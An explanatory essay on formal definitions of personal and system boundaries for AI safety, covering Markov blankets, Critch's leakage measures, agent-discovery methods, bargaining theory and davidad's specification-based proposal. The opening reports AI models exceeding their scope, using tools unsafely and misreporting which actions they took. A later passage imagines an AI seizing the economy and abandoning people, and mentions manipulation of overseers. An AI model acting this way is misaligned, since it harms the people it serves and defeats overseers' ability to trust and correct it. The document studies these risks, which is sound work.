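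The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse, and on September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Jain said it was also less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had and had not taken. The two faults are worse together, because a user who doesn't know that an agent has exceeded its scope has no reason to stop it or repair the damage.

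## Can the boundary of a person or system be defined mathematically?

Claude Mythos 5 wrongly treated everything it could reach as part of its exercise, including other people's systems. An agent that has to respect boundaries needs a way to find them, and so does any program that checks its actions. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has proposed one mathematical definition for the boundaries of cells, people, computer networks and countries.

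Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, quotes Critch's examples of boundaries, which include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a local network and a national border. Some are in physical space and others in an abstract space such as cyberspace. The separation is causal, meaning events on one side affect the other mainly through the boundary. It is also approximate, since sound passes through a fence and some germs get through skin.

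Critch stresses that "boundary" doesn't just mean an arbitrary constraint or a social norm. If boundaries depend on what affects what, a machine might be able to detect them by measurement, without being taught local customs.

### Markov blankets

The usual mathematical tool for separating a system from its surroundings is the *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of the system statistically independent of the outside. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) traces the idea to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who used it to identify which variables matter for inferring the values of others.

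Suppose a street lamp is on half the time. A person's eye registers its state correctly 90% of the time, and the person's brain matches what the eye registered 90% of the time. The brain then matches the lamp 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so anyone who knows whether the lamp is on can predict the brain's state better than by guessing. But for someone who already knows what the eye registered, the lamp adds nothing. If the eye registered "on", the chance that the brain did too is 90%, whether the lamp is on or off. The eye is therefore a Markov blanket between the brain and the lamp:

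P(brain, lamp | eye) = P(brain | eye) · P(lamp | eye)

If the person could also feel the lamp's warmth, the blanket would have to include the skin as well as the eye.

In a diagram of causes and effects, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. It has to include the other causes because two causes of the same effect become linked once the effect is known. A cough, for example, may come from a cold or from smoke. Someone who hears the cough and then smells smoke has less reason to suspect a cold.

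If an eye is the Markov blanket between a brain and a lamp, the equation that defines the blanket stays the same when the brain and the lamp swap places. The equation therefore doesn't show which of them is inside, or whether the eye carries information inward or outward.

### Interior, boundary and environment

Critch adds direction, time and a tolerance for leaks in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, which lists impact penalties among eight problems that a better notion of boundaries might help with. The definition divides the full state of the world at each moment into four parts:

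| Part | Symbol | Example for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Interior, which Critch calls the viscera | V | Brain and other organs |
| Active boundary, which the interior mainly controls | A | Speech and movements |
| Passive boundary, which the environment mainly controls | P | What the eyes, ears and skin register |
| Environment | E | Everything else |

Together, the parts must cover everything without counting anything twice, but they don't have to be separate regions of space. With a perfect boundary, the environment affects the interior only through P, and the interior affects the environment only through A.

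Critch measures leaks with *mutual information*. I(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits one learns about X from Y if one already knows Z. The leakage inward and outward at each time step is:

infiltration = I(next V and next A; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(next P and next E; V | A, P, E)

"Next" refers to the value one step later. Infiltration is the information the environment provides about the system's next state beyond what the system's present state, including its perceptions, already provides. Exfiltration is the reverse, such as when somebody can read a person's thoughts even though the person has said and done nothing. Both are zero if the boundary is perfect.

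To measure the leak over a longer period, Critch allows either the average over all the steps or the largest value at any single step. A leak of 1 bit that happens once in 1,000 steps has an average of only 0.001 bits but a maximum of 1 bit.

Suppose the environment contains one bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One step later, a bit inside the system matches it 90% of the time, although the outside bit left no trace at the boundary. To someone who doesn't know the outside bit, the inside bit is a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. For someone who does know it, the remaining uncertainty is:

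0.9 · log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 · log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

The infiltration is the difference, about 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if the two always matched and 0 if they matched half the time.

Now suppose the passive boundary has registered the outside bit, as when a person reads a sign. The inside bit may match the outside bit as often as before, but the infiltration is 0 because the boundary already contains the information.

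These formulas measure how well one side predicts the other, which can differ from how strongly one side affects the other. If the outside bit were 1 99% of the time and the inside bit always copied it, the outside would completely control the inside. The infiltration would still be only about 0.08 bits, because the outside bit would almost always be the same. The formulas also don't measure harm, since a faint magnetic field and a fatal dose of radiation could count as leaks of the same size.

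### What makes the system a living one

A sealed, empty box might also have very little leakage. Critch's definition of a living system therefore requires the interior and boundary to carry out a decision-making process that keeps the whole arrangement going.

A *decision rule* takes the present V, A and P and gives the probabilities of the next V and A. Because it can't use E, it describes the system perfectly only if there is no infiltration. If something reaches the interior without passing through the boundary, the rule's predictions get worse, and the size of the error is a second sign of how well the boundary is holding. On this definition, a system survives as long as its rule still fits. A good fit means only that the system's decisions explain what it does, not that it decides well.

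No real system fits Critch's definition perfectly. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a simpler account of that definition, lists airborne viruses and the faint brain waves people give off as examples of leaks. It says people try to keep such leaks small because they want to take in information and decide for themselves what to do with it. The post defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket, but the definition doesn't address whether the person agreed to it.

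### A grasshopper that may jump either way

A Markov blanket is normally a fixed set of variables, but animals move around and replace the matter they are made of. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates this problem with a grasshopper. Suppose a model has one variable for each small region of space at each moment, and the grasshopper may hop left or right depending on what it senses. A blanket around both possible landing places also encloses some empty air, because the grasshopper lands in only one of them. A blanket around only the places where the grasshopper is certain to be no longer encloses it once it jumps.

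Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) turns this into a general argument, which it credits to Sam Eisenstat. The argument applies to anything whose movements depend on what happens around it, including almost everything people would call an agent.

Demski calls it a mathematical error to wait to see where the grasshopper goes and then draw the blanket, because whether a set of variables is a blanket depends on the model's probabilities before anyone learns the values. An observer who already knew every value could learn nothing about one variable from another, so any set would count as a blanket.

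A modeller could instead use variables that describe the grasshopper wherever it goes, but building that model requires already knowing which part of the world is the grasshopper, so the Markov blanket isn't needed to find it.

John Wentworth, another researcher, replied that this argument covers only "structural" blankets, which consist of nodes in a given causal diagram. More generally, a blanket can consist of any variables that make the inside independent of the outside. These could include the temperature of an animal's skin and the light falling on it, wherever the skin is, so the blanket moves with the animal when it jumps.

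Demski then marked the whole post "no longer endorsed", but later narrowed this to a note that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that blankets must fit neatly into a causal model. The title now includes an exception for "non-causal" blankets.

The withdrawal was partial because Wentworth's solution has a drawback. Critch's definition needs cause and effect to tell perceptions from actions, and Demski sees no easy way to recover that distinction if the variables have no simple relation to a causal diagram. Wentworth still considers agents' boundaries to be basically Markov blankets, but agrees that the simplest version leaves out something about where the agent is. For example, an AI has to find a person's skin before it can track the skin's temperature.

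### Blankets that move

Beck and Ramstead have tried to find moving Markov blankets in data. Their algorithm labels each small part of a system as inside an object, on its boundary or in the environment, and the labels can change at every time step. A part that leaves the object has to pass through the boundary first. The algorithm searches for a labelling that gives a simple and accurate description of how the whole system behaves.

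The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated fuse. Critics had argued that a flame can't have a Markov blanket, because the material in it keeps changing. The algorithm received 200 recordings of flames travelling along the fuse, each with the temperature, fuel and oxidizer at 200 points. It labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary. When a flame went out, the object disappeared. Some runs gave odder answers, such as labelling the burned part of the fuse as the object, but those answers fitted the data less well.

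In a simulated cell, the algorithm found five objects: the disordered mixture from which the cell formed, an early and a late form of the membrane, and an early and a late form of the nucleus. It counted the membrane and the nucleus twice because it treated a part as a new object when the part's behaviour changed. An AI that protected a child on this basis might conclude, after a few years, that the child no longer existed and that a different person had taken the child's place.

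*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) applies the algorithm to product design. It notes that the algorithm finds whichever blanket the data support best, with no guidance about what that blanket should mean or do. In a kitchen, the result could be the surface of a cup.

### One system, many blankets

Sometimes the data support several boundaries almost equally well. Beck and Ramstead also tried their algorithm on Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a ball swings into a row of hanging balls and the ball at the far end swings out. The algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the resting ones as the environment. Its second most common labelling treated the resting balls as a boundary between the object and the environment. People see the toy in both ways.

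The number of candidate boundaries is enormous. A system with only 20 variables has about a million possible subsets, and every tiny part of a physical system has its own Markov blanket at every moment. Beck and Ramstead narrow these down by simplicity, which is a sensible way to choose a description but doesn't determine whom an AI should leave alone.

Systems with boundaries can also be nested. A cell is part of a person's body, the person is part of a household, and the household is part of a country. An AI that respected only the country's border could do anything to the people inside it.

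Even at a single scale, the edge of a person can depend on what the person is doing. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick. For some activities it makes sense to count the stick as part of the person who acts and observes, and for others as part of the surroundings. An AI that works online faces the same difficulty with a phone or an email account. Abel and colleagues conclude that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and add that the choice of boundary can change important things, such as which policy is best for the agent.

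Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) tests a program that looks for simulated agents in unlabelled data. The program groups variables that carry information about one another. It then checks whether each group has a blanket, allowing for a small leak, and if the check fails it tries again with fewer groups. The program quickly merged agents that interacted or shared resources. It also merged agents that behaved identically, such as separate solar panels that all responded to the sun in the same way. An AI that merged two close colleagues like this could not represent anything one of them did to the other as crossing a boundary.

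The program also tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed during the recording. The state of a door's lock might be one of these if nobody tried to open the door, even though the lock is an important part of the boundary.

*Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) assigns each point in space a value between 0 and 1, rather than a yes or no, for how independent the inside and outside are, given the blanket around that point. This suits boundaries that are firmer in some places than others, but a rule against crossing them would still need a threshold.

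### Is the blanket in the world or in the model?

Markov blankets are best known outside statistics through the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to Friston's *free energy principle*, anything that persists is separated from its surroundings by a blanket and acts to keep its observations unsurprising. Critch divides the world in nearly the same way but does not assume that living things minimize surprise. Critch thinks living things are more likely to exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers.

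Demski's post endorses Jelle Bruineberg's critique of Friston, *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. According to the critique, a blanket is a property of the variables in a statistical model, but writers on the free energy principle often treat it as a physical edge that can cause things to happen. In the street lamp example, if a modeller leaves the skin out of the model, the eye alone is the blanket, but the lamp still warms the skin.

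Some philosophers reply that we shouldn't expect a general theory of agents to pick out a single boundary, and that using further assumptions to choose one isn't arbitrary. Others argue that an organism has to treat itself as separate from whatever it is learning about, so the blanket is at least part of the organism's own model. Beck and Ramstead, who work within Friston's framework, concede that a blanket indicates a possible way to divide a system in two "and nothing else". They value their labels for making good predictions and don't claim that the labels describe a deeper reality.

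A boundary can be useful in a safety rule even if it isn't the only real one. Armies can respect the border between two countries even though people chose where to draw it. But the AI must not be able to redraw the boundary to suit itself. If an agent could choose the variables that define the boundary, it might choose a set that made a stranger's server part of its own exercise.

Abel and colleagues go further than Bruineberg and argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on a frame of reference, which includes a choice of boundary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then depend on perspective and not be an objective feature of a system.

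*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) describes a related infinite regress. If a system needs an outside agent to distinguish it from its surroundings, that agent needs another, and so on. A system that determined its own boundary would stop the regress, but the paper leaves that possibility aside and concentrates on how a system can start its own actions.

### Starting from choices

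*Cartesian frames* describe an agent by what it can choose. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame as a set of acts, a set of states of the environment, and a function that gives the outcome for each combination. In one of their examples, a driver chooses between two roads. The numbers show how much the driver likes each outcome:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
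|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If somebody closed the highway, the table would lose its second row, and the driver could no longer be sure of an outcome worth 5. A frame can therefore express exactly what an intrusion takes away from a person. It can also express how several agents, such as the departments of a company, combine into a larger one.

However, the framework assumes a division into agent and environment and provides no way to find one. Swapping the rows and columns gives another valid frame, in which the weather is the agent and the driver is its environment. The agent in a frame can also choose any row whatever the column, so the separation is complete and there is no leakage to measure. Critch describes the definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* as being much like a Cartesian frame extended over time, with the agent divided into an interior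 and a boundary.

### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It slips in the wrong direction 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it tries to go left, the chance is 30%, so it tries to go right. When the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and gives the mouse a chance to learn this, the mouse starts going left.

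The algorithm identifies the mouse's choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its goal, because the choice responds to where the cheese is. The mouse also changes direction if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time. But it stops adapting to the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets any cheese. The algorithm therefore classifies the mouse's position as something that matters to the mouse only as a means to the cheese.

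The experimenter has to supply the list of variables and be able to change how each one works, in ways that the agent can notice. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which variables are chosen. Their proof that the algorithm finds every decision and goal without error also assumes that agents always choose optimally, which people don't. To test a person this way, an AI would have to keep changing the results of the person's actions, which might itself be an intrusion.

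The method identifies where decisions are made, which is not always where a boundary lies. It doesn't count a thermostat as an agent, because the thermostat would behave the same way if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together do count, because the designers would have built it differently for such a heater. Most policies trained by reinforcement learning don't count once training ends, for the same reason as the thermostat, although the training process does. A person under anaesthetic would not count as an agent either, even though their skin is still a boundary that an AI should not cross.

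### What people have to supply

None of these approaches starts from the bare world. Each needs some information in advance:

| Approach | What people supply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Critch's definition | A proposed division into interior, boundary and environment, and the probabilities of what happens next | The leakage in each direction, in bits |
| Beck and Ramstead's algorithm | Measurements of many small parts, and the number of objects to look for | A changing label for each part |
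| Cartesian frames | A division into agent and environment, and the outcome of each combination | What the agent can bring about, alone or with others |
| *Discovering Agents* | A list of variables, and experiments on how they work | Which variables are decisions and which are goals |

Some more recent mathematics has the same starting point. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) defines the best possible predictive models of an environment, of an agent, and of the two together. The environment model predicts observations from actions, and the agent model predicts actions from observations. All three definitions require the signals to be already divided into actions and observations.

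People can specify the boundaries of many computer systems. An engineer can list the machines behind a firewall and the connections it allows, and an agent's designers can use that list without settling what makes something an agent. Nobody has a similar list for a human body and mind. Critch's formulas could measure how much leaks into a person, but someone would first have to decide which variables make up the person.

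## When is crossing a boundary a violation?

Even a complete list of the variables that make up a person would not tell an AI how to treat that person. A burglar and an invited guest both come through the front door, and a surgeon cuts the same skin as an attacker. Where a boundary lies is one question, and which crossings are wrong is another:

| Event | What crosses | What people ask when they judge it |
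|---|---|---|
| A burglar enters a house | A person | Did the owner agree? |
| A surgeon removes a tumour | A blade | Did the patient agree, and to this operation? |
| A friend passes on bad news | Information | Is it true, and did the listener want to know? |
| Smoke drifts over from next door | Particles | How much smoke is there, and does it do any harm? |

### Permission to cross

Agreement matters in most of these cases. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) gives the example of Alex, who wants to hug his boss in a place where people don't touch each other without permission. The boss's personal space is a boundary, and asking first is the *protocol*, the accepted procedure for crossing it.

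In Critch's formal definition, the rough counterpart to permission is a living system's decision rule, which describes what the system does next. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Each crosses the other's boundary, but neither crossing is a violation, because each organism opens its membrane by following its own decision rule, and that rule keeps working afterwards.

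Consent between people requires more than acting on one's own decision rule. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint does that, and so does someone who signs a contract because the other side lied. Designers would need standards for threats and deception to exclude these cases, and the definition does not include any.

Consent also has limits. In another of Critch's examples, a homeowner lets an electrician in to repair a thermostat. The electrician may work on the wiring but may not rig the thermostat to send messages from the homeowner's email account. Sometimes nobody can ask for consent, as when a patient arrives at a hospital unconscious. Doctors then rely on laws and customs about what to assume.

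Software can record permission more exactly. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) connects boundaries with the object-capability model, an approach to computer security that Mark Miller has worked on. The model is meant to ensure that only the programs that should be able to read or change a resource can do so. Permission to read corresponds to seeing inside a boundary, and permission to write to controlling what is there, but people can't set such permissions for their bodies or minds.

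### What each side can go home to

Critch introduced boundaries to fill a gap in bargaining theory, the mathematics of how people share the gains from a deal. The standard solutions depend on a *disagreement point*, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. The best known, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains:

(u₁ − d₁) · (u₂ − d₂)

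Here u₁ and u₂ are what the two sides get from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get without one.

Suppose Ann and Bob can earn 100 together and nothing apart, and care only about the money. The solution gives them 50 each. Now suppose Ann can threaten to do 40 worth of damage to Bob's house if he refuses her terms. Bob's disagreement point drops to −40, so the solution gives Ann 70 and Bob 30. Ann gains 20 from the threat even if she never carries it out.

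The theory treats the disagreement point as fixed. Critch objects that in real life each side can respond to what happens in the talks by changing what the other gets outside them. John Nash, who devised the solution, wrote about this limitation in 1953. The disagreement point stays fixed only if something protects it. For example, if Bob can go home and Ann can't touch his house, he gets 0 without a deal, whatever she threatens.

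A boundary can therefore supply a natural zero point, which utility theory lacks. Adding 10 to all of someone's utilities leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, so we can't tell from the utilities which outcome counts as being left alone.

To find the disagreement point, Critch first asks whether a strong physical boundary already separates the two sides, then whether a social convention protects a boundary between them. If neither exists, Critch asks whether both sides would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which side they would be on.

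This protection matters most when one side is much stronger. An AI that could cut off a town's water could demand almost anything in return for leaving it on, unless the AI was not allowed to interfere with the water supply.

### Safety without all of ethics

David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, hopes to use boundaries in a specification that an AI's plans must provably meet. He set out the idea in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), an early version of the thinking behind ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. The term "open agency" comes from Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which argues for combining human guidance with many AI systems instead of relying on one opaque agent.

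The architecture separates three jobs: modelling the world and asking people what they want, planning within that model, and acting. It depends on four hypotheses:

- People and AI systems can build a world model that is accurate enough for the purpose and that people can understand.
- A specification much simpler than all of ethics is enough for safety. Dalrymple calls this the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*, where "deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions.
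- Computers can prove limits on how badly a plan might do according to the model and the specification.
- Designers can set time limits on an AI's tasks so that it avoids making its results permanent.

More exactly, the deontic sufficiency hypothesis assumes that there is a set of human-understandable features of possible futures, each with a score of zero or less. It holds that if all the scores are close to zero, humanity is very likely to be safe from extinction and similar disasters, and that keeping the scores there is feasible with technology that science can provide.

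Dalrymple is looking for a property, Q, that lies between two extremes:

everything people would endorse on ideal reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ the AI doesn't kill everyone

Q has to be strong enough to rule out a catastrophe, but it can leave out most of what people care about. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie (2023) report Dalrymple's analogy that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect people's ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

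Most of the requirements would be prohibitions, such as those on physically hurting people or making them more likely to die. Dalrymple proposes to express most of these as prohibitions on violating Markov blankets. AI assistants would help people write the requirements, and some would look for gaps in the current list by searching for futures that satisfy it but that people would strongly object to.

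At first, while the AI was building large-scale infrastructure, the scores would count only the difference its own actions made. Measuring that difference again requires a baseline. Later the AI would have to keep the scores near zero whoever was to blame, so it would have to protect boundaries as well as respect them.

Dalrymple prefers a formal property to having people judge each plan directly, because their judgements are inconsistent between people and in the same person at different times. Dalrymple cites laws as a precedent and argues that drawing clearer lines around definitely bad acts has done much to reduce them.

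How complete Q has to be depends partly on how long people rely on it, because a missing requirement that hardly matters over three weeks could lead to great damage over 30 years. According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple hoped for requirements that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody found a better solution. But Dalrymple's post suggests that the AI's main policy might run for decades.

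One reviewer who examined the plan in detail disagreed mainly with its hypotheses about the world model and the proofs. He or she thought it implausible that anyone could use this approach to build and run a provably safe robot factory. In March 2024 Dalrymple marked the original post as largely outdated, because the thesis for Safeguarded AI had replaced it.

### Why such an AI might not cure cancer

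Dalrymple admits that a specification built on boundaries could direct an AI to protect people from violence and pandemics, which reach them from outside, but probably not to make sure nobody dies of cancer, because "cancer takes place inside the Markov Blanket." The AI would have to cross the patient's boundary to remove the cancer.

Most patients with a tumour would agree to an operation, but their consent can help only if the specification includes it. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Chris Lakin, Dalrymple considers a patient who has agreed to surgery. An overzealous AI protector might stop the blade at the skin, and the patient could do nothing about it. It might also block a vaccination.

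Dalrymple thinks the solution is what Critch calls boundary protocols, which are formal versions of asking permission. He told Lakin that these would be strictly better than boundaries alone, but that he did not know how to work out the mathematics. Until someone does, people have to decide what counts as valid consent, and an AI can at most check whether they have recorded that consent.

Dalrymple also agreed with Lakin that protecting boundaries would cover much but not all of safety. Clean air and clean water, for example, would probably need separate requirements.

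### Boundaries without sharp edges

A formal rule needs a definite answer to whether something is inside a boundary, and for living things there often isn't one. Nave (2022) points out in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* that organisms continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries. A commenter on Lakin's dialogue asks how much of a toxic substance one person may give another before it counts as a violation. The carbon dioxide in somebody's breath is presumably fine, and perhaps a little alcohol is too, but a lot is not.

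Thresholds deal with many of these cases. A limit of 79 decibels would work almost as well as one of 80. Where the facts are uncertain, designers can choose a cautious limit and keep the AI well within it.

Setting a limit cautiously doesn't help when protecting one party more means intruding on another. The same comment asks when a fetus acquires a boundary. The earlier the rule sets that moment, the more it restricts what the pregnant woman may do with her own body. The comment also asks whether euthanasia is always a violation if a body's boundary depends on staying alive. People disagree about these cases even when they agree on all the biology, so more precise measurement won't settle them.

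Boundaries also depend on the situation. A reader of Critch's posts pointed out that two people locked in a tiny closet can't keep any personal space, though they still need some way to get along. Another reader replied that personal space isn't a boundary in the technical sense. A rule against breaking anyone's skin does work as well in a closet as in a field, but a rule that an AI must stay one metre away from everyone would fail in a closet or an ambulance. Distances and similar limits therefore have to vary with the setting, and people already adjust them by convention.

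### Can boundaries come before negotiation?

Critch uses boundaries to define where bargaining starts, but many boundaries result from bargaining. Countries settle their borders in treaties, and neighbours agree on where to put a fence. The reader who gave the closet example suggested asking which boundaries would work well for the people involved, instead of taking boundaries as given.

Part of the reply is that a person's skin separates them from their surroundings whether or not anybody has agreed to respect it. The result of an old negotiation can also be the starting point for a new one. For example, someone who bought a house last year can still go home to it if today's negotiation fails.

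Even so, Critch's last test is hard to apply to land or money, because predicting what both sides would have agreed to beforehand is also a bargaining problem. Critch speculates that many kinds of living systems would develop norms of respect for boundaries, which would make such norms less arbitrary.

Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Critch's post, suggested that each time talks fail, the two sides may escalate the conflict and then bargain again behind tighter, less comfortable boundaries. A country that has lost a province, for instance, may next negotiate over its capital. The disagreement point then depends on how far the conflict has gone.

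A machine therefore can't discover every boundary by measurement. The comment on Lakin's dialogue proposes that designers use the boundaries the law already protects, which vary from place to place. Using legal boundaries would make a system easier to introduce, but it would also protect unjust arrangements, such as a border that an invader drew last year. Like the starting-state baseline for impact penalties, this approach assumes that things are roughly as they should be when the AI starts work. People would need a way to change the boundaries without the AI treating the change as an attack.

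### Itching, aeroplanes and border crossings

Philosophers have argued for decades about what happens if nobody may cross another person's boundary. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick pictured a line around each person in "moral space" and asked whether others may ever cross it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that he accepted only a minimal state, which protects life, liberty, property and contracts. Dalrymple has proposed a similar role for a "night watchman" AI and traces the phrase to Nozick.

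Nearly everything people do sends something across someone else's boundary. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, imagines a pollutant from cars, planes, lawnmowers and toaster manufacturing whose only effect is to make people itch once a year. It crosses their boundaries because it lands on their skin without permission.

In Nozick's tradition, stealing a pin violates someone's rights just as stealing a fortune does. If the size of the harm doesn't matter, making someone itch takes as much social good to justify as taking their spare kidney. Pollution reaches many people, so this rule would forbid most industry and transport, and perhaps most uses of fire. Flying a plane would also be a problem, because it exposes everyone below to a tiny risk.

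Nozick saw this and rejected a ban on all such risks because it "would ill fit a picture of a free society." He proposed letting people cross a boundary if they compensate whoever is inside. Full compensation leaves that person no worse off than if the crossing had not happened.

Compensation also requires choosing a baseline. Nozick asked whether, if a person's position was already getting worse, it should be compared with the position they were in or the one they were heading for, and he left the question open. Designers of impact penalties face the same choice between the starting state and inaction. Without further limits, the compensation rule would also let an AI take a kidney from anyone it could pay enough afterwards.

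Sobel argues that Nozick's solution and those of later libertarians are all inadequate, and recommends instead letting the seriousness of a crossing count. A modest benefit to others could then justify causing someone an itch but not the loss of a kidney. Boundaries would lose the absolute strength that made them attractive to libertarians. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) argues that Nozick's case for the minimal state fails at every step.

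Sobel notes that libertarians can't simply let custom decide how much pollution is acceptable, because custom also allows taxes that libertarians call a violation of property. AI designers who only want to prevent disasters aren't committed to that view of property, so they can adopt existing limits on pollution and risk.

These limits have to apply to the total risk each person faces. Suppose each action by an AI may expose a person to a one-in-a-million chance of death, and AI systems take 1,000 such actions a day near the same person. If the risks are independent, the chance that this person dies within a year is 1 − 0.999999³⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 31%, even though every action was within the limit. Forbidding every crossing is unworkable, but a cap on each person's total exposure could work if someone tracks it across all the systems involved.

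### When boundaries conflict

Nested boundaries can conflict. If a child calls for help from a locked bedroom, an AI can't reach the child without crossing the boundary of the family's home.

Dalrymple is mainly concerned with the boundaries of individual humans, somewhat with those of animals and plants, and perhaps with those of nations and institutions. If the designers rank people above the groups they belong to, the AI may enter the home. Such a ranking is a moral choice, though a fairly uncontroversial one in this case.

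It doesn't help when the conflict is between two people. A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* argued that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right, although it would have violated his boundaries. The author replied that the theory might need a rule such as minimising net violations, but disliked how similar this was to utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total good they do.

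The way an AI combines violations can change which plan it chooses. Dalrymple once proposed that the night watchman judge a future by the citizen who fares worst. Suppose one plan inflicts a violation of size 3 on one person, and another inflicts violations of size 2 on a million people. An AI that looks only at the worst case chooses the second plan, while one that adds up all the violations chooses the first. If being killed is the worst possible violation, the worst-case rule also can't settle whether to kill Hitler, because somebody dies either way.

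An AI told never to violate a boundary can be left with no permitted action when every option violates one. The definition of a boundary doesn't indicate which violation to accept. Designers can settle common conflicts in advance with an order of priority. For other conflicts, the AI would have to ask people, if there is time.

### Harm that crosses no boundary

The same commenter described an AI that takes over the whole economy and waits until people have forgotten how to run it. The AI then stops maintaining the systems that keep people alive, and everybody dies even though it never touched anyone.

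The compilation's author answered that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. A promise gives people something to plan around, and breaking it takes that away. This reasoning covers an AI that agreed to run the power stations, but people can also come to depend on a system that never promised them anything.

Dalrymple's more general answer is that Q can require a minimum of good things as well as prohibit harms. Dalrymple's post gives the example of everyone keeping access to enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. An AI that let people starve would then fail the specification, whatever it had promised. A specification made only of boundaries can't rule out neglect, but the deontic sufficiency hypothesis allows other requirements that can. This example adds a lot to the specification, however, because an AI that must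 guarantee everyone's standard of living has to oversee much of the economy.

Persuasion is harder to deal with because a lie reaches the mind through the ears, just as an honest warning does, so Critch's measure of leakage would be zero for both. Critch still wants to count some influence as a violation. The compilation quotes a passage saying that an AI must not interfere with people's perceptions, actions or thoughts in a way that makes them less able to decide for themselves whether to correct it.

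This describes the right concern, but it doesn't provide a test. A good argument may change someone's mind more than a lie does, so the size of the change doesn't show whether the AI has manipulated anybody. Honesty doesn't rule out a violation either. In one of Critch's examples, Cory has violent thoughts about a friend, David, and is expected to keep them private, because hearing them would make David feel threatened. Designers can forbid clear cases, such as lying to the people who oversee the AI. In other cases, somebody has to judge what the AI said, to whom, and what that person would otherwise have been free to decide.
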